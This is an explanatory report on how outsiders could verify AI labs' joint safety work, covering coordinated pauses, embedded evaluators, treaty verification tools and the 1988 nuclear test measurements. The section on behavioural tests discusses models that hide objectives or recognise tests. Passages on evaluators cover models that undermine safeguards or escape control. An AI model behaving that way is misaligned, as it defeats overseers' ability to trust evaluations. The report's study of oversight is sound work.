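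Two labs can also slow down at the same time without coordinating. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, notes that OpenAI and Anthropic reported slowing some reinforcement learning, the training stage that rewards a model for successful attempts at a task. Both did so after a series of incidents in which models misbehaved. Each lab had its own reason to be careful, so the similar timing is weak evidence of an agreement between them.

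### How a coordinated pause would work

Alaga and Schuett (2023), in *Coordinated pausing*, had already described what an agreement to slow down might contain. Their scheme has five steps:

1. Developers or outside organisations test frontier models for dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to help design a biological weapon.
2. If a model fails, its developer stops training it. The developer also stops work on similar models, holds back their release, restricts access to any it has already released, and does not publish related research.
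3. The other developers learn of the failure and pause their own work on similar models.
4. The developer that found the danger contains the model, studies why it failed and adds safeguards.
5. Developers resume only when they have met agreed safety thresholds.

The scheme could rely on public pressure, an agreement among developers, contracts with a shared auditor, or law. With a shared auditor, one organisation would test several companies' models, and all the companies would pause if any model failed. The auditor's contracts would have to let it warn the other companies of a failure. Alaga and Schuett considered competition law one of the main obstacles to the scheme, and thought a shared auditor might avoid some of the problems it raises.

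The scheme leaves two difficult questions open, and Alaga and Schuett did not propose thresholds for either. A developer needs to know how badly a model must do to fail, and its rivals need to know which of their models count as similar. If Alder's model fails a test of hacking skills, Birch could argue that its own model has a different design and keep training it.

Alaga and Schuett cite a survey of 51 experts in which 93 percent thought that labs should pause if they found sufficiently dangerous capabilities. The survey found little support for having labs scrutinise one another, although OpenAI and Anthropic did roughly that two years later.

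### Anthropic's six-week delay

On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a model learns from a very large dataset. Smaller-scale research continued. As an experiment, Anthropic also promised to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research, which aims to make models more powerful. That is less than a quarter of the shortest wait Amodei suggested the law should require.

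The delay differs from Alaga and Schuett's pause, which begins when a model fails a test and lasts until developers meet safety thresholds. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay, and it is planned to end in January. The most important difference is that it does not require anything of Anthropic's rivals.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated the effect of the six-week training delay in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (December 2026). In its model, the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, about 5 to 7 percent of the six weeks. This is plausible, since other labs keep working and Anthropic's smaller experiments continue. The estimate depends on the group's assumptions, but it suggests that one lab can do very little to slow the field by itself.

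The delay could still matter as a signal if it makes rivals more willing to slow down. For that, they would have to believe it was real. An outsider can check very little:

| Claim | What an outsider can see | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic moved the start of pretraining to January | At most, a later release date, which could have other causes | A training schedule from before the decision, and records of when the run began |
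| It did so to improve safety | Its own explanation | Internal documents on the decision, and a list of the work done in the meantime |
| It waits 14 days before using a new model for capabilities research | Nothing | Records of when researchers first used the model |

The schedule matters because a lab can describe an ordinary delay as caution. Anthropic's dates imply that pretraining would otherwise have started by about 20 December. If the computers or data would not have been ready until January, Anthropic gave up nothing by making the announcement. Monitoring a lab's chips might show when a run began, but not when the lab had originally planned to start it.

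By 5 December, no other lab had publicly matched the six-week delay or the 14-day wait, though rivals had had less than a week to respond. Altman responded to Anthropic's earlier promise to admit outside evaluators by pledging in September that OpenAI would do the same (Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*). This is how Amodei hopes a "Race to the Top" will work, with one company adopting a practice and its rivals copying it to compete for staff and customers. Such competition can change a rival's practices without any joint work or even a conversation between the labs.

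### Who the embedded evaluators are

Before labs began to embed evaluators, outside testers usually saw only the finished model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have prevented the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. A model may also do harm while only the lab's staff are using it. Many risks also depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every place where a model runs.

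Anthropic announced its first partner, Accenture, on 18 September. Accenture's AI business, Faculty, will test models and their safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) said that a team from METR, the non-profit testing organisation, had started to receive employee-like access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team has six members and that Anthropic gives them equipment and workspace. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, the group behind the virology test that the AI Safety Fund supported.

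OpenAI followed on 16 November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which names four organisations. METR is one of them, so it now works inside two rival labs.

| Evaluator | Host | Task | Staff or duration, where announced |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Anthropic | Assess risks and publish the results | Six people |
| Accenture | Anthropic | Test models and safeguards | Five-year investment |
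| Apollo Research | OpenAI | Find out whether models try to undermine their own safeguards, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months |
| METR | OpenAI | Look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Another assessment, of monitoring, under discussion |
| Transluce | OpenAI | Judge how well OpenAI's own alignment tests work | Six weeks from early December |
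| Goodfire | OpenAI | Examine the inside of models to monitor and debug training | Team of interpretability researchers |

Google has no comparable arrangement on the public record. It did join Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI in the pilot behind METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which assessed the risk that AI agents used inside the companies might escape control. The pilot was a month-long assessment rather than a permanent team, but it shows that four rivals can accept the same evaluator.

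### How much access they get

The phrase "employee-like access" can describe very different arrangements. Altman used it in September, but Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says its own access is "not comparable" to an employee's. Transluce can test a handful of models, at least one of them unreleased, and read their raw chains of thought. It can also see selected internal tests and many records from earlier training runs. It can ask for more access during the pilot, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it.

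Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). None can read OpenAI's internal messages on Slack. Apollo can speak freely only with employees whom OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches its team, Apollo must tell OpenAI before having a substantive conversation.

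These limits matter because an evaluator has to know what to ask for. Suppose Birch's training records look normal, but three engineers are worried about a test that Birch quietly dropped. An evaluator might learn of the problem from Slack or a chance conversation, but probably not from an approved list of documents and people. Employees with doubts may also stay silent if they know the company will hear about the conversation.

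OpenAI replied that there were no standards yet for embedded evaluations and that it expected to deepen the relationships over time. It also said evaluators could ask to speak to employees not on the approved list. Mowshowitz points out that OpenAI presented the programme as fulfilling the White House Accord and did not mention Altman's stronger pledge. The programme may well meet the Accord, which does not specify how much an evaluator must see, but it falls short of what Altman promised.

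### What they may publish

Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* ("Six independent evaluators move into Anthropic") that Anthropic cannot veto METR's conclusions but can remove non-public information from its reports. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

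METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers know roughly how much is missing. But METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Another expert might have drawn a different conclusion from it, and outsiders can't check this without seeing the evidence.

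Anthropic said the redactions were meant to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". This is a reasonable concern, especially for a company that wants the field to slow down. But it is also likely to limit cooperation between the labs, because Anthropic does not want to give its rivals information about how AI speeds up its own research, even though that information would help them judge the danger.

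OpenAI's terms are similar, with some extra restrictions. It can ask Apollo to redact confidential information, but it can't ask for a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. Transluce controls the text of its report but can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. It will give the full version to the OpenAI Foundation board's Safety and Security Committee. Transluce has also promised to report which access requests OpenAI refused. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) likewise calls Apollo's right to explain the limits of its work an essential part of the agreement.

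A separate rule, quoted by Mowshowitz, covers evidence from conversations. Apollo may publish something an employee told it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal. The rule protects OpenAI from rumours and honest mistakes, but it also means some published findings will rest partly on the company's own word.

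### Who pays and who can remove them

Under Anthropic's own criteria, evaluators should not hold shares in the company or depend on it financially or operationally, but it acknowledges that there is no settled system for funding independent evaluation. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. Accenture is large enough to survive without Anthropic, but it earns money by helping other companies use AI, so a report that frightened customers could hurt its business.

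Transluce is not accepting payment for its pilot, although OpenAI pays for computing and provides devices and workspace. Transluce's *Independence and Transparency Policy* discloses that 32 percent of its 2025 revenue came from donations by Anthropic employees and 6 percent from OpenAI employees. None came from the companies themselves. A sceptic might therefore worry more that Transluce will favour Anthropic, OpenAI's rival, than that it will be soft on OpenAI. Publishing the figures lets readers consider both possibilities.

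METR receives model access and tokens, the units in which labs charge for model use, from the companies it assesses. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) quotes METR's statement that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts lab staff. Gyges argues that rules for financial auditors would probably disqualify METR, and that it has too few people for the job.

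Gyges's most serious objection is that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks, but a bank can't send its supervisor away when a report is unwelcome. OpenAI's evaluators are in a similar position. OpenAI approved Transluce's staff, and it can decline to renew a pilot that lasts six weeks or four months. Transluce can appeal a dispute to executives and then to the board committee, but not to anyone outside OpenAI. A law requiring embedded evaluators, as Amodei proposed in November, could fix this if it also stopped labs from choosing and dismissing them freely.

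So far, METR has been willing to criticise Anthropic in public. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an Anthropic risk report and wrote that it did not "adequately support its conclusion". METR objected, among other things, to how Anthropic had interpreted a small survey about the use of its models. Anthropic still gave METR more access five months later. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold.

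These reviews are good evidence that METR does not just repeat what its host says, but weaker evidence about what would happen in a crisis. Anthropic could accept a dispute over a warning threshold fairly easily, particularly when METR agreed that the overall risk was low. A finding that forced Anthropic to withdraw a profitable model would be a stronger test.

### What tests of behaviour cannot settle

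Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, raise a problem that would remain even if every evaluator were fully independent. Governments increasingly want evidence that a model has no hidden objectives. Evaluators mostly study what a model does, but a model that conceals an objective during testing can behave the same way as a model that never had one.

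A clean test result would then be no evidence that a model is honest. If honest models and models with a hidden objective both always pass, the likelihood ratio is 1. If the deceptive models instead fail 20 percent of the time, the ratio is 1 ÷ 0.8, or 1.25, and a pass raises the probability that the model is honest from 50 percent to only 56 percent. Passing ten independent tests would raise the ratio to about 9, but a model that can recognise one test can probably recognise the others, so the results would not be independent.

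Seth and Sankarapu accept behavioural tests for some purposes. Such tests are enough to show that a model has a particular ability, because one success proves it. They are also often adequate for measuring bias or how well a model copes with unusual inputs. Seth and Sankarapu object to using them to claim that something dangerous is absent.

Seth and Sankarapu propose adding evidence from inside the model, using methods such as linear probes, which are simple detectors that read a model's internal activity. In one study they cite, probes caught 95 to 99 percent of deceptive answers while wrongly flagging 1 percent of honest ones. Even that error rate could produce many false alarms. If 100 of 100,000 answers were deceptive, a probe that caught 95 of them would also flag 999 honest ones, so fewer than one flag in eleven would be correct. They accept that methods like these are not yet mature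 enough to settle the question alone.

OpenAI's programme will give outside evaluators some of the access they have usually lacked. Goodfire will examine the inside of models, and Apollo and METR will see versions saved at different points in training. Apollo and METR can then look for when an unwanted behaviour appeared, which a test of the finished model could not show. The labs would still choose which versions the evaluators see.

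Hidden objectives in a model matter less for checking whether two labs worked together, because people's work and decisions leave emails, access logs and dated files. Employees can hide or destroy these records, but they would find it harder to erase every trace than a model would to behave well during a test.

### Could evaluators in two labs confirm joint work?

An evaluator working inside a lab is well placed to show that an agreement changed what the lab did, which is the hardest level of claim to verify. Suppose two labs, Alder and Birch, announce that each has agreed to delay a training run by six weeks. An evaluator inside Alder could find an October plan to start the run on 1 December, a message from Birch proposing the delay, and a new plan to start on 12 January. This would show that Alder changed its schedule, and probably why. An evaluator inside Birch could look for the matching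 message and a similar change.

METR works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI, but its published assignments do not cover dealings between the two. Its first task at OpenAI concerns misbehaviour in a single training run. METR staff in one lab presumably can't pass confidential information to colleagues in the other, and both labs would want that restriction. Each lab could also redact its half of the evidence, so METR might publish a conclusion about joint work that readers would have to take on trust.

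Apollo's rule on conversations would be a particular obstacle because much cooperation consists of people talking. If an OpenAI researcher told Apollo about weekly calls with Anthropic, Apollo would need a second source or OpenAI's formal confirmation before it could publish this. If Apollo had only OpenAI's confirmation, outsiders would again be relying on OpenAI's word, as they were after Chris Lehane's remarks in September.

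Ajeya Cotra of METR, giving a personal view, doubts that labs share much in private. She writes that a private programme for sharing evidence between labs has "been tried and it's very difficult in practice", for social and legal reasons. Researchers mainly learn about their rivals' safety work from published papers and reports, which often leave out the practical details they need. Her account is hard to reconcile with the Frontier Model Forum's claim that its private channel has led to concrete improvements at member companies, unless the channel works almost exclusively for jailbreaks.

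Cotra also thinks most of the labs' safety claims are too vague to verify, so evaluators should focus on producing and publishing new evidence. Claims about joint work are too vague as well, and even complete access to both labs would not fix that. For a specific agreement, such as a shared six-week delay, both labs could give METR written permission to compare their records and publish the result. The contracts Alaga and Schuett imagined in 2023 went further by letting an auditor warn one lab about what it had found at another.

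## The 1988 US–Soviet nuclear test measurements and the verification designs proposed for AI

An evaluator working inside two rival labs can compare their records only if both labs agree. In 1988, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to something similar on a far more secret subject, when each let the other's scientists measure a nuclear explosion at its test site. Proposals for verifying AI agreements borrow heavily from nuclear arms control. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, by the engineering firm Amodo, cites the 1988 experiment as an inspiration.

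### The dispute over 150 kilotons

In July 1974, Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which limited the yield (energy released) of underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, about ten times that of the Hiroshima bomb. Both governments said they were complying, but the US Senate had not approved the treaty. From 1981, the US government repeatedly accused the Soviet Union of "likely" violations.

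The accusations came from seismic readings. A large underground explosion sends waves through the Earth, and stations around the world record their strength. Seismologists average the readings into a magnitude, M, and convert it into a yield in kilotons, q, with a formula:

M = A + B × log q + bias correction

The constants A and B come from past explosions of known yield. The bias correction allows for differences in the rock beneath each test site. Hot rock under Nevada weakens the seismic waves, while the rock under the Soviet site in Kazakhstan lets them through more easily, so the same bomb looks bigger there. When American scientists applied the Nevada formula to an 80-kiloton test in Alaska, they estimated its yield at 300 kilotons.

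van der Vink and Paine (1993), in *The Politics of Verification*, blame the accusations on this correction. In 1977, the US Air Force's scientific advisers chose a value about half as large as the data suggested, which made some Soviet tests near the limit look like violations. The government also described seismic estimates as accurate only to within a factor of two, meaning that 95 percent of readings of a 150-kiloton test would fall between 75 and 300 kilotons. Defense officials told Congress that a test measured at 150 kilotons might therefore really be 300. But the chance of a 300-kiloton test giving so low a reading was less than 1 in 40, and a government planning to cheat could not count on such luck.

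Seismologists could also have narrowed the range by combining estimates from different kinds of seismic wave. If Z independent methods each have an uncertainty factor of K, the combined factor is K^(1/√Z). Two methods that each have a factor of 2 give a combined factor of about 1.6, and three give about 1.5.

### A cable beside the bomb

President Reagan wanted a different method, called CORRTEX, which works at the test site. Engineers drill a second hole about ten metres from the bomb and lower an electrical cable into it. As the shock wave spreads, it crushes the cable, and instruments on the surface record how fast the cable shortens. Scientists estimate the yield from that speed and the properties of the rock. The administration expected the result to be accurate to within a factor of 1.3, at least for tests above 50 kilotons in familiar rock. But a one-metre error in the distance between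 bomb and cable can change the estimate by about 50 kilotons.

The Soviet Union preferred seismic measurement. In December 1987, the two governments agreed to allow either method and to test both on explosions of 100 to 150 kilotons, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S.-Soviet Pact Calls for Joint Blast Verification System Tests*. Photographs in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *JVE at Nevada Test Site* show American crews loading 130,000 pounds of CORRTEX equipment for the flight to the Soviet site.

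The first explosion of the Joint Verification Experiment took place in Nevada on 17 August 1988. CORRTEX measured it at 155 to 163 kilotons, according to a Washington Post report cited by van der Vink and Paine, so the American test appeared to break the limit. The Soviet news agency TASS reported that distant Soviet stations had measured 140 kilotons, the planned yield. The two results are compatible because a method accurate to within a factor of 1.3 could measure a 140-kiloton explosion as anything from 108 to 182 kilotons. American officials accepted measurement error as an explanation for their own test, although they had for years treated similar readings of Soviet tests as likely violations.

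The second explosion followed at Semipalatinsk, in Kazakhstan, on 14 September. That day, the White House said the experiments had demonstrated the effectiveness of CORRTEX, "our preferred method" (Reagan Library, 1988). The seismologists Sykes and Ekstrom then used seismic data to estimate the yield at 113 kilotons, very close to the on-site measurements (1989: *Comparison of Seismic and Hydrodynamic Yield Determinations*). Their uncertainty factor was 1.62, well below the official factor of two. They could check the result because the explosion had shaken the ground far beyond the test site, where neither government controlled the evidence.

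### What became public and what followed

The two governments got much better evidence from the experiment than the public did. The United States refused to release the Soviet yield data, which covered the September test and five earlier ones. A Soviet deputy foreign minister said his delegation had suggested publishing the experiment's data and the Americans had refused. A court dismissed a freedom-of-information lawsuit over the data after the Soviet Union broke up. Under a National Archives schedule, the Energy Department will transfer its files on the experiment, some of them classified, to the archives 30 years after the treaty ends.

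Outsiders learned more from a Soviet journal, which in 1989 published the yields of many earlier explosions. Van der Vink and Paine compared four of them with readings from a station in Norway and found all four agreed to within 30 percent. The published yields also helped with other tests, because seismologists can use any explosion of known size to correct their estimates of others at the same site.

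The governments completed new verification rules, and the Senate approved the treaty in September 1990. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Joint Verification Experiment* credits the experiment with making this possible and with starting cooperation between American and Soviet weapons laboratories. Viktor Mikhailov, who led the Soviet technical team in Nevada, considered personal contact with American physicists the experiment's main result.

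Van der Vink and Paine, however, argue that the Reagan and Bush administrations used the dispute over verification to delay a complete test ban, which both administrations opposed. CORRTEX can measure an announced test but can't detect a secret one, because it requires advance notice and a hole beside the bomb. Enforcing a complete ban would require detecting secret tests. A former Pentagon official wrote in 1988 that some people in government saw CORRTEX's limitation as an advantage.

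Two AI labs could create a similar distraction, for example by documenting a joint test in great detail while avoiding the question of whether either would delay a model that failed it.

### How governments could check an AI agreement

Two reports describe in detail how one country could check another's AI development. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) surveys the possible tools and estimates how long each would take to develop. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) sorts the tools into six layers, each of which could in principle check an agreement by itself. Miles Brundage of AVERI co-wrote the second report.

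Suppose that the United States and China agree not to train models above a certain size. In the scheme that Baker and colleagues propose, each country confidentially declares its large data centres and what it uses them for. The other country then has four questions to answer:

1. Did the declared work happen as described?
2. Did that work comply with the agreement?
3. Did the declared data centres do any other large-scale work?
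4. Does the country have any hidden data centres?

A verification scheme is limited by the type of cheating it is least likely to detect. If inspectors would catch 95 percent of false declarations but only 30 percent of hidden data centres, a country that wanted to cheat would build a hidden data centre.

| Tool | How it works | What it can detect | Scher and Thiergart's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
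| Chip security features | The chip runs only approved system software and signs a record of its work | A false account of how a model was trained, or a switch to another model before a test | 1–4 years to confirm that a tested model is the one in use |
| Location checks | A chip answers signals from several servers, and the delays show roughly where it is | Chips that have left their declared site | 2–4 years |
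| Separate monitoring devices | A device reads data passing between chips, or a secure processor sits beside each chip in a tamper-proof case | Work that does not match the declaration | 2–5 years for the secure processors |
| Power and network sensors | Inspectors record a chip's normal pattern during approved work and look for departures from it | Large undeclared jobs | Under 2 years |
| Partial re-running | A computer that both sides trust repeats random parts of the declared work | Invented or altered results | 1–5 years |
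| Data-centre inspection | Inspectors count chips and check their identity numbers | Missing or substituted chips | Under 1 year |
| Staff interviews | Inspectors question AI staff in a neutral place | Contradictions in the official account | Under 1 year |
| Whistleblower programmes | Employees get protection and a safe way to report | Violations that employees know about | Under 1 year |

Baker and colleagues also count national intelligence work, such as spying and intercepting messages, as a separate layer. They agree that methods relying on people are closest to ready, because governments already use them to enforce other rules.

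Chip security features would show the most about what a chip is doing, but they are hard to trust. Some AI chips already have a version of them, but in 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke an Intel security component that had a high security certification. A flaw built into the hardware can be impossible to repair, and replacing four million AI chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Separate devices avoid part of this problem because engineers can design them for security alone and attach them to existing chips. Both countries would still have to make sure the devices contained no hidden tools for spying or sabotage.

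Scher and Thiergart made their estimates in November 2024 and call them rough. In 2026, some of the technical tools were still at the pilot stage. Amodo was building a system to re-run work on a rack of Nvidia chips. Another company, Lucid Computing, was operating a test site where a government-funded team publishes its results, including unfavourable ones. Amodo has an interest in optimism about the equipment it makes, so the failures published from Lucid's site may be a better guide to progress.

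### How a whistleblower programme would work

A large AI project is hard to hide from its own staff. Baker and colleagues counted 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini, not counting the builders and suppliers who might notice a secret data centre. A government that broke an agreement would have to deceive many of these people or rely on their silence.

Some employees might have evidence of a violation without realising it. An engineer who trained a model on 20,000 chips, for example, may not know that the government declared only 8,000. Baker and colleagues therefore suggest letting employees privately read the declarations about their own work and point out errors.

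Employees also need a way to report violations without their government watching. Ordinary encrypted messages are not enough if the government has cameras in the office or has tampered with the computers. Baker and colleagues propose that relevant employees regularly visit a building that the inspectors control. If everyone stays for the same length of time, a long visit won't give a whistleblower away. Inspectors could also offer rewards for reports, but pay only after independently confirming the allegation, to discourage false ones.

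The method could still fail if a government used a small, loyal team and told everyone else very little. Baker and colleagues warn that there may also be fewer possible witnesses as AI takes over more engineering work.

### Proving that a training run did not happen

Most of these tools are designed to show that something is not happening. To show that nobody used a data centre for a forbidden training run, inspectors have to account for nearly all of its computing time.

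Suppose a data centre runs 10,000 chips for 30 days, which comes to 7.2 million chip-hours. The forbidden run would need 2 million. If inspectors can confirm that permitted work took up 6 million, only 1.2 million remain, too few for the forbidden run. The calculation is harder in practice because chips often repeat operations to save memory. An operator could claim that its chips did 1.5 operations for every one a job needed, and secretly use a third of the chips' work for something else.

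Another approach makes a forbidden training run impractical. Chips that train a large model together must exchange huge amounts of data, while chips that answer text questions send very little. Inspectors could divide a data centre into groups of, say, 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and slow ones between groups. Scher and Thiergart think this would take less than a year to develop. Inspectors would not need to see any code, but they would not learn what the chips were doing.

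Even a successful check of this kind would not be evidence of joint safety work, because two labs that had never spoken to each other could still prove that neither had trained a forbidden model.

### Proving that joint work did happen

Two labs that claim to have worked together need proof of presence, meaning evidence that something happened, which is easier to provide than proof of absence. Baker and colleagues point out that when a rule only requires someone to do a piece of computing work, inspectors need to answer just the first of the four questions. They don't have to search for hidden data centres, because a secret project elsewhere would not affect whether the declared work was done.

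The labs also have different incentives from countries bound by an arms agreement. A country that breaks an agreement tries to hide the evidence, while labs that cooperated can choose to show evidence of their work. The main risk is that labs will invent or exaggerate their cooperation, so outsiders need records that would be hard to fake.

Take Alder and Birch, the two invented labs, and suppose they say that they ran Alder's 400 test scenarios on Birch's unreleased model. Several of the tools could support this claim:

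- **Logs of shared computing.** If the labs rented the computers from another company, that company's records could show when each lab logged in, which program ran and for how long. The company could confirm these facts without seeing the scenarios.
- **Signed results.** Confidential Computing, a security feature of some chips, can run an agreed program on Alder's scenarios and Birch's model without showing either lab the other's secrets. The chip then signs the result. UK AISI has already tried this kind of confidential safety test in a pilot with Anthropic and the group OpenMined.
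- **Partial re-running.** An outsider with access to the model could repeat 20 of the 400 tests at random. If the labs had invented 40 of the results and each would fail to reproduce, the outsider would have about an 88 percent chance of finding at least one. The labs would have to save the model and its exact settings, because models can answer the same question differently each time.
- **Staff interviews.** An interviewer, perhaps an evaluator embedded in one of the labs, could ask researchers at both labs separately about the same meeting or failed test. The labs could rehearse a general story, but it would be harder to rehearse every detail.

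The logs and signed results would be good evidence of an exchange, but they would not show that researchers from both labs had designed the scenarios together. Interviews and dated drafts would help show that. Computing records cannot show that Birch later held back its model because of the results.

Whistleblowers are less useful here than in exposing a forbidden training run, where the employees who work on the run see the violation. If Alder and Birch made up their joint project, most of their employees would have no way of knowing whether colleagues elsewhere in the company had done the work. Only the supposed participants could say with confidence that it never happened, so a false claim is much easier to expose if it names them.

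Chip counts, location checks and limits on connections between chips do almost nothing to verify this kind of claim. Power sensors could also miss work this small. Baker and colleagues designed their system for projects that use thousands of chips for months, and the power used by a set of 400 tests could fall within the sensors' margin of error. Outsiders have no equivalent of the seismic stations that recorded the 1988 explosions, so they depend on the labs, or a company that works with them, to release the evidence.

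The tools for proving absence would still matter for some claims by labs. When Anthropic says that it has delayed pretraining its next model until January, it is claiming that a large training run is not happening. Outsiders would need to know about all of Anthropic's large groups of chips to confirm this. If Alder and Birch say that they have published all their results, that is also a claim about absence. Signed records could prove that the published tests took place, but could not rule out unpublished tests with embarrassing results. The labs could partly solve this by registering the full list of tests with an outsider before running them.

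### Whether companies can learn from states

Verification methods for rival governments may not work for rival companies. The United States and the Soviet Union had spies and satellites, and the fear of nuclear war gave them a strong reason to negotiate. A lab can't lawfully spy on its competitors, and it can leave a voluntary scheme that becomes inconvenient. Some kinds of inspection are also riskier for a lab. A bomb's yield reveals little about how to build the bomb, but a few details of a training method could help a competitor immediately.

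In technical terms, though, companies should be easier to check. Scher and Thiergart assume that a government might spend billions of dollars evading inspectors. Baker and colleagues prepare for a country whose chip designers, manufacturers and data-centre operators all help it to cheat. Two American labs might instead rent computers from an independent company. Inspectors who trust the suppliers can skip several checks, as Baker and colleagues note. For example, they don't have to compare a chip's circuits with its design, and they can use the chip's own activity counters instead of separate sensors. Governments can also order companies to hand over records, which they can't easily do to one another.

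This answer works less well for Google, which designs its own AI chips and owns data centres, so it would supply some of the evidence about itself. Scher and Thiergart say their methods could also apply to companies, but they left studying weaker adversaries more closely to later work. Their time estimates may therefore be too long for a scheme that only has to guard against a dishonest company.

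Proving that labs did joint safety work takes much less technology than verifying an international treaty, so the labs' willingness to provide proof matters more. OpenAI and Anthropic needed no special equipment for their 2025 exchange, and there is no public evidence that their second round fell through because they lacked a way to check each other's work.

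## What a joint effort would have to publish to be believed

Labs that have really worked together can choose to prove it, but they need to know how much evidence would convince a careful outsider. Simple arithmetic with likelihood ratios helps them estimate this.

### Adding up the evidence

An outsider starts with some odds that the effort is real (the prior odds) and multiplies them by the ratio for each independent piece of evidence. The result is the posterior odds:

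posterior odds = prior odds × ratio 1 × ratio 2 × ratio 3 …

Odds of 3 to 1 mean three chances in four, or 75 percent.

Suppose the two invented labs, Alder and Birch, announce that they have built a safety test together. The project might be hollow, meaning that their staff talked but built nothing together. The outsider starts with even odds that the project is real. All the ratios below are invented.

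| Evidence | Likelihood ratio | Odds so far | Probability that the work is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | – | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| Alder announces the project | 1.5 | 1.5 to 1 | 60% |
| Birch gives its own detailed account | 2 | 3 to 1 | 75% |
| The labs publish the test and a record of who did what | 8 | 24 to 1 | 96% |
| An outside evaluator reports on the work | 5 | 120 to 1 | 99.2% |

Alder's announcement is weak evidence because Alder would want credit even for a hollow project. If it would announce 90 percent of real projects and 60 percent of hollow ones, an announcement multiplies the odds that the project is real by 0.9 ÷ 0.6, or 1.5. The published test is the strongest evidence because it is hard to produce without doing the work. All four pieces of evidence together would move even a sceptic who gave the project a 10 percent chance of being real to 93 percent.

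Each ratio has to allow for the evidence already counted. If Birch only posts a copy of Alder's press release, the outsider learns almost nothing new about the work. Once Alder has announced the project, Birch might post the same text for 95 percent of real projects and 90 percent of hollow ones. The ratio is then about 1.06, and the probability rises from 60 to 61 percent. The December 2026 statement on cryptography is a real example. OpenAI's copy confirms that the company stands behind the text, but adds hardly any evidence for its claims about the discoveries.

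Birch's own account is more useful as evidence because it can include details that Alder left out, and an outsider can check the two accounts for contradictions.

The calculation can also go wrong if the labs are willing to fake everything. Suppose that one hollow project in 20 is a deception, and that the labs behind it would produce all four pieces of evidence as readily as honest labs would. The combined ratio then falls from 120 to about 17, and the probability falls from 99.2 percent to just under 95 percent. More documents that such labs could also fake would never raise the probability much above 95 percent. To be more confident than that, the outsider needs evidence that the labs do not control.

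One kind of convincing evidence is an admission that harms whoever makes it. In July 2026, Anthropic published an attack on HAWK, a digital signature scheme that was a candidate for a NIST standard. The Hacker News (2026) found no independent reproduction of the attack, but reported that HAWK's designers withdrew the scheme on 29 July. They had good reason to defend their work, so their withdrawal is strong evidence that the attack was sound. The nearest equivalent in a joint safety effort is a lab accepting a rival's criticism of its model, as OpenAI did in 2025.

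### What a silent year shows

If Alder and Birch publish nothing more for a year, the outsider should become less confident. Suppose a real effort has a 0.7 probability of publishing something within a year, and a hollow one has a 0.1 probability. The chance of a silent year is then 0.3 for a real effort and 0.9 for a hollow one, so silence divides the odds that the effort is real by three. An outsider who had reached 3 to 1 after the labs' two statements would be back at even odds. If the labs had published something, the odds would have risen sevenfold.

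The philosopher Christopher Stephens proved in a 2011 paper that, under plausible assumptions, absence of evidence is evidence of absence when evidence is a matter of probability. But silence can be very weak evidence that a joint effort isn't real. If the labs were testing a model's knowledge of biological weapons, a real effort might have only a 20 percent chance of publishing anything. A year of silence would then multiply the odds that the effort is real by 0.89, which would lower an outsider's confidence from 75 percent to only 73 percent.

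To estimate how likely this project was to publish, the outsider therefore has to consider why the labs might stay quiet. Madsen and Yousefi, two behavioural scientists at the London School of Economics, suggest that silence often reflects a conflict between a source's motives. A lab may want credit for its work but also worry about lawsuits, thieves and competitors. A second year of silence should usually count as weaker evidence against the project being real than the first, because a real project that published nothing in its first year is probably one the labs mean to keep secret.

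Failure to answer a direct question can be more revealing. *When No Reason For Is A Reason Against* (Eva and Hartmann, 2017) shows that under certain conditions the lack of an argument for a claim is a good argument against it. If a journalist asks Alder for one dated example of something the project changed, and Alder replies only that the partnership has been valuable, the reply counts against that claim, provided that Alder could have given an example safely. Brundage and colleagues similarly recommend in *Frontier AI Auditing* that auditors draw an adverse conclusion when a company refuses access without a good reason, as existing auditing standards already allow.

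### A minimum public record

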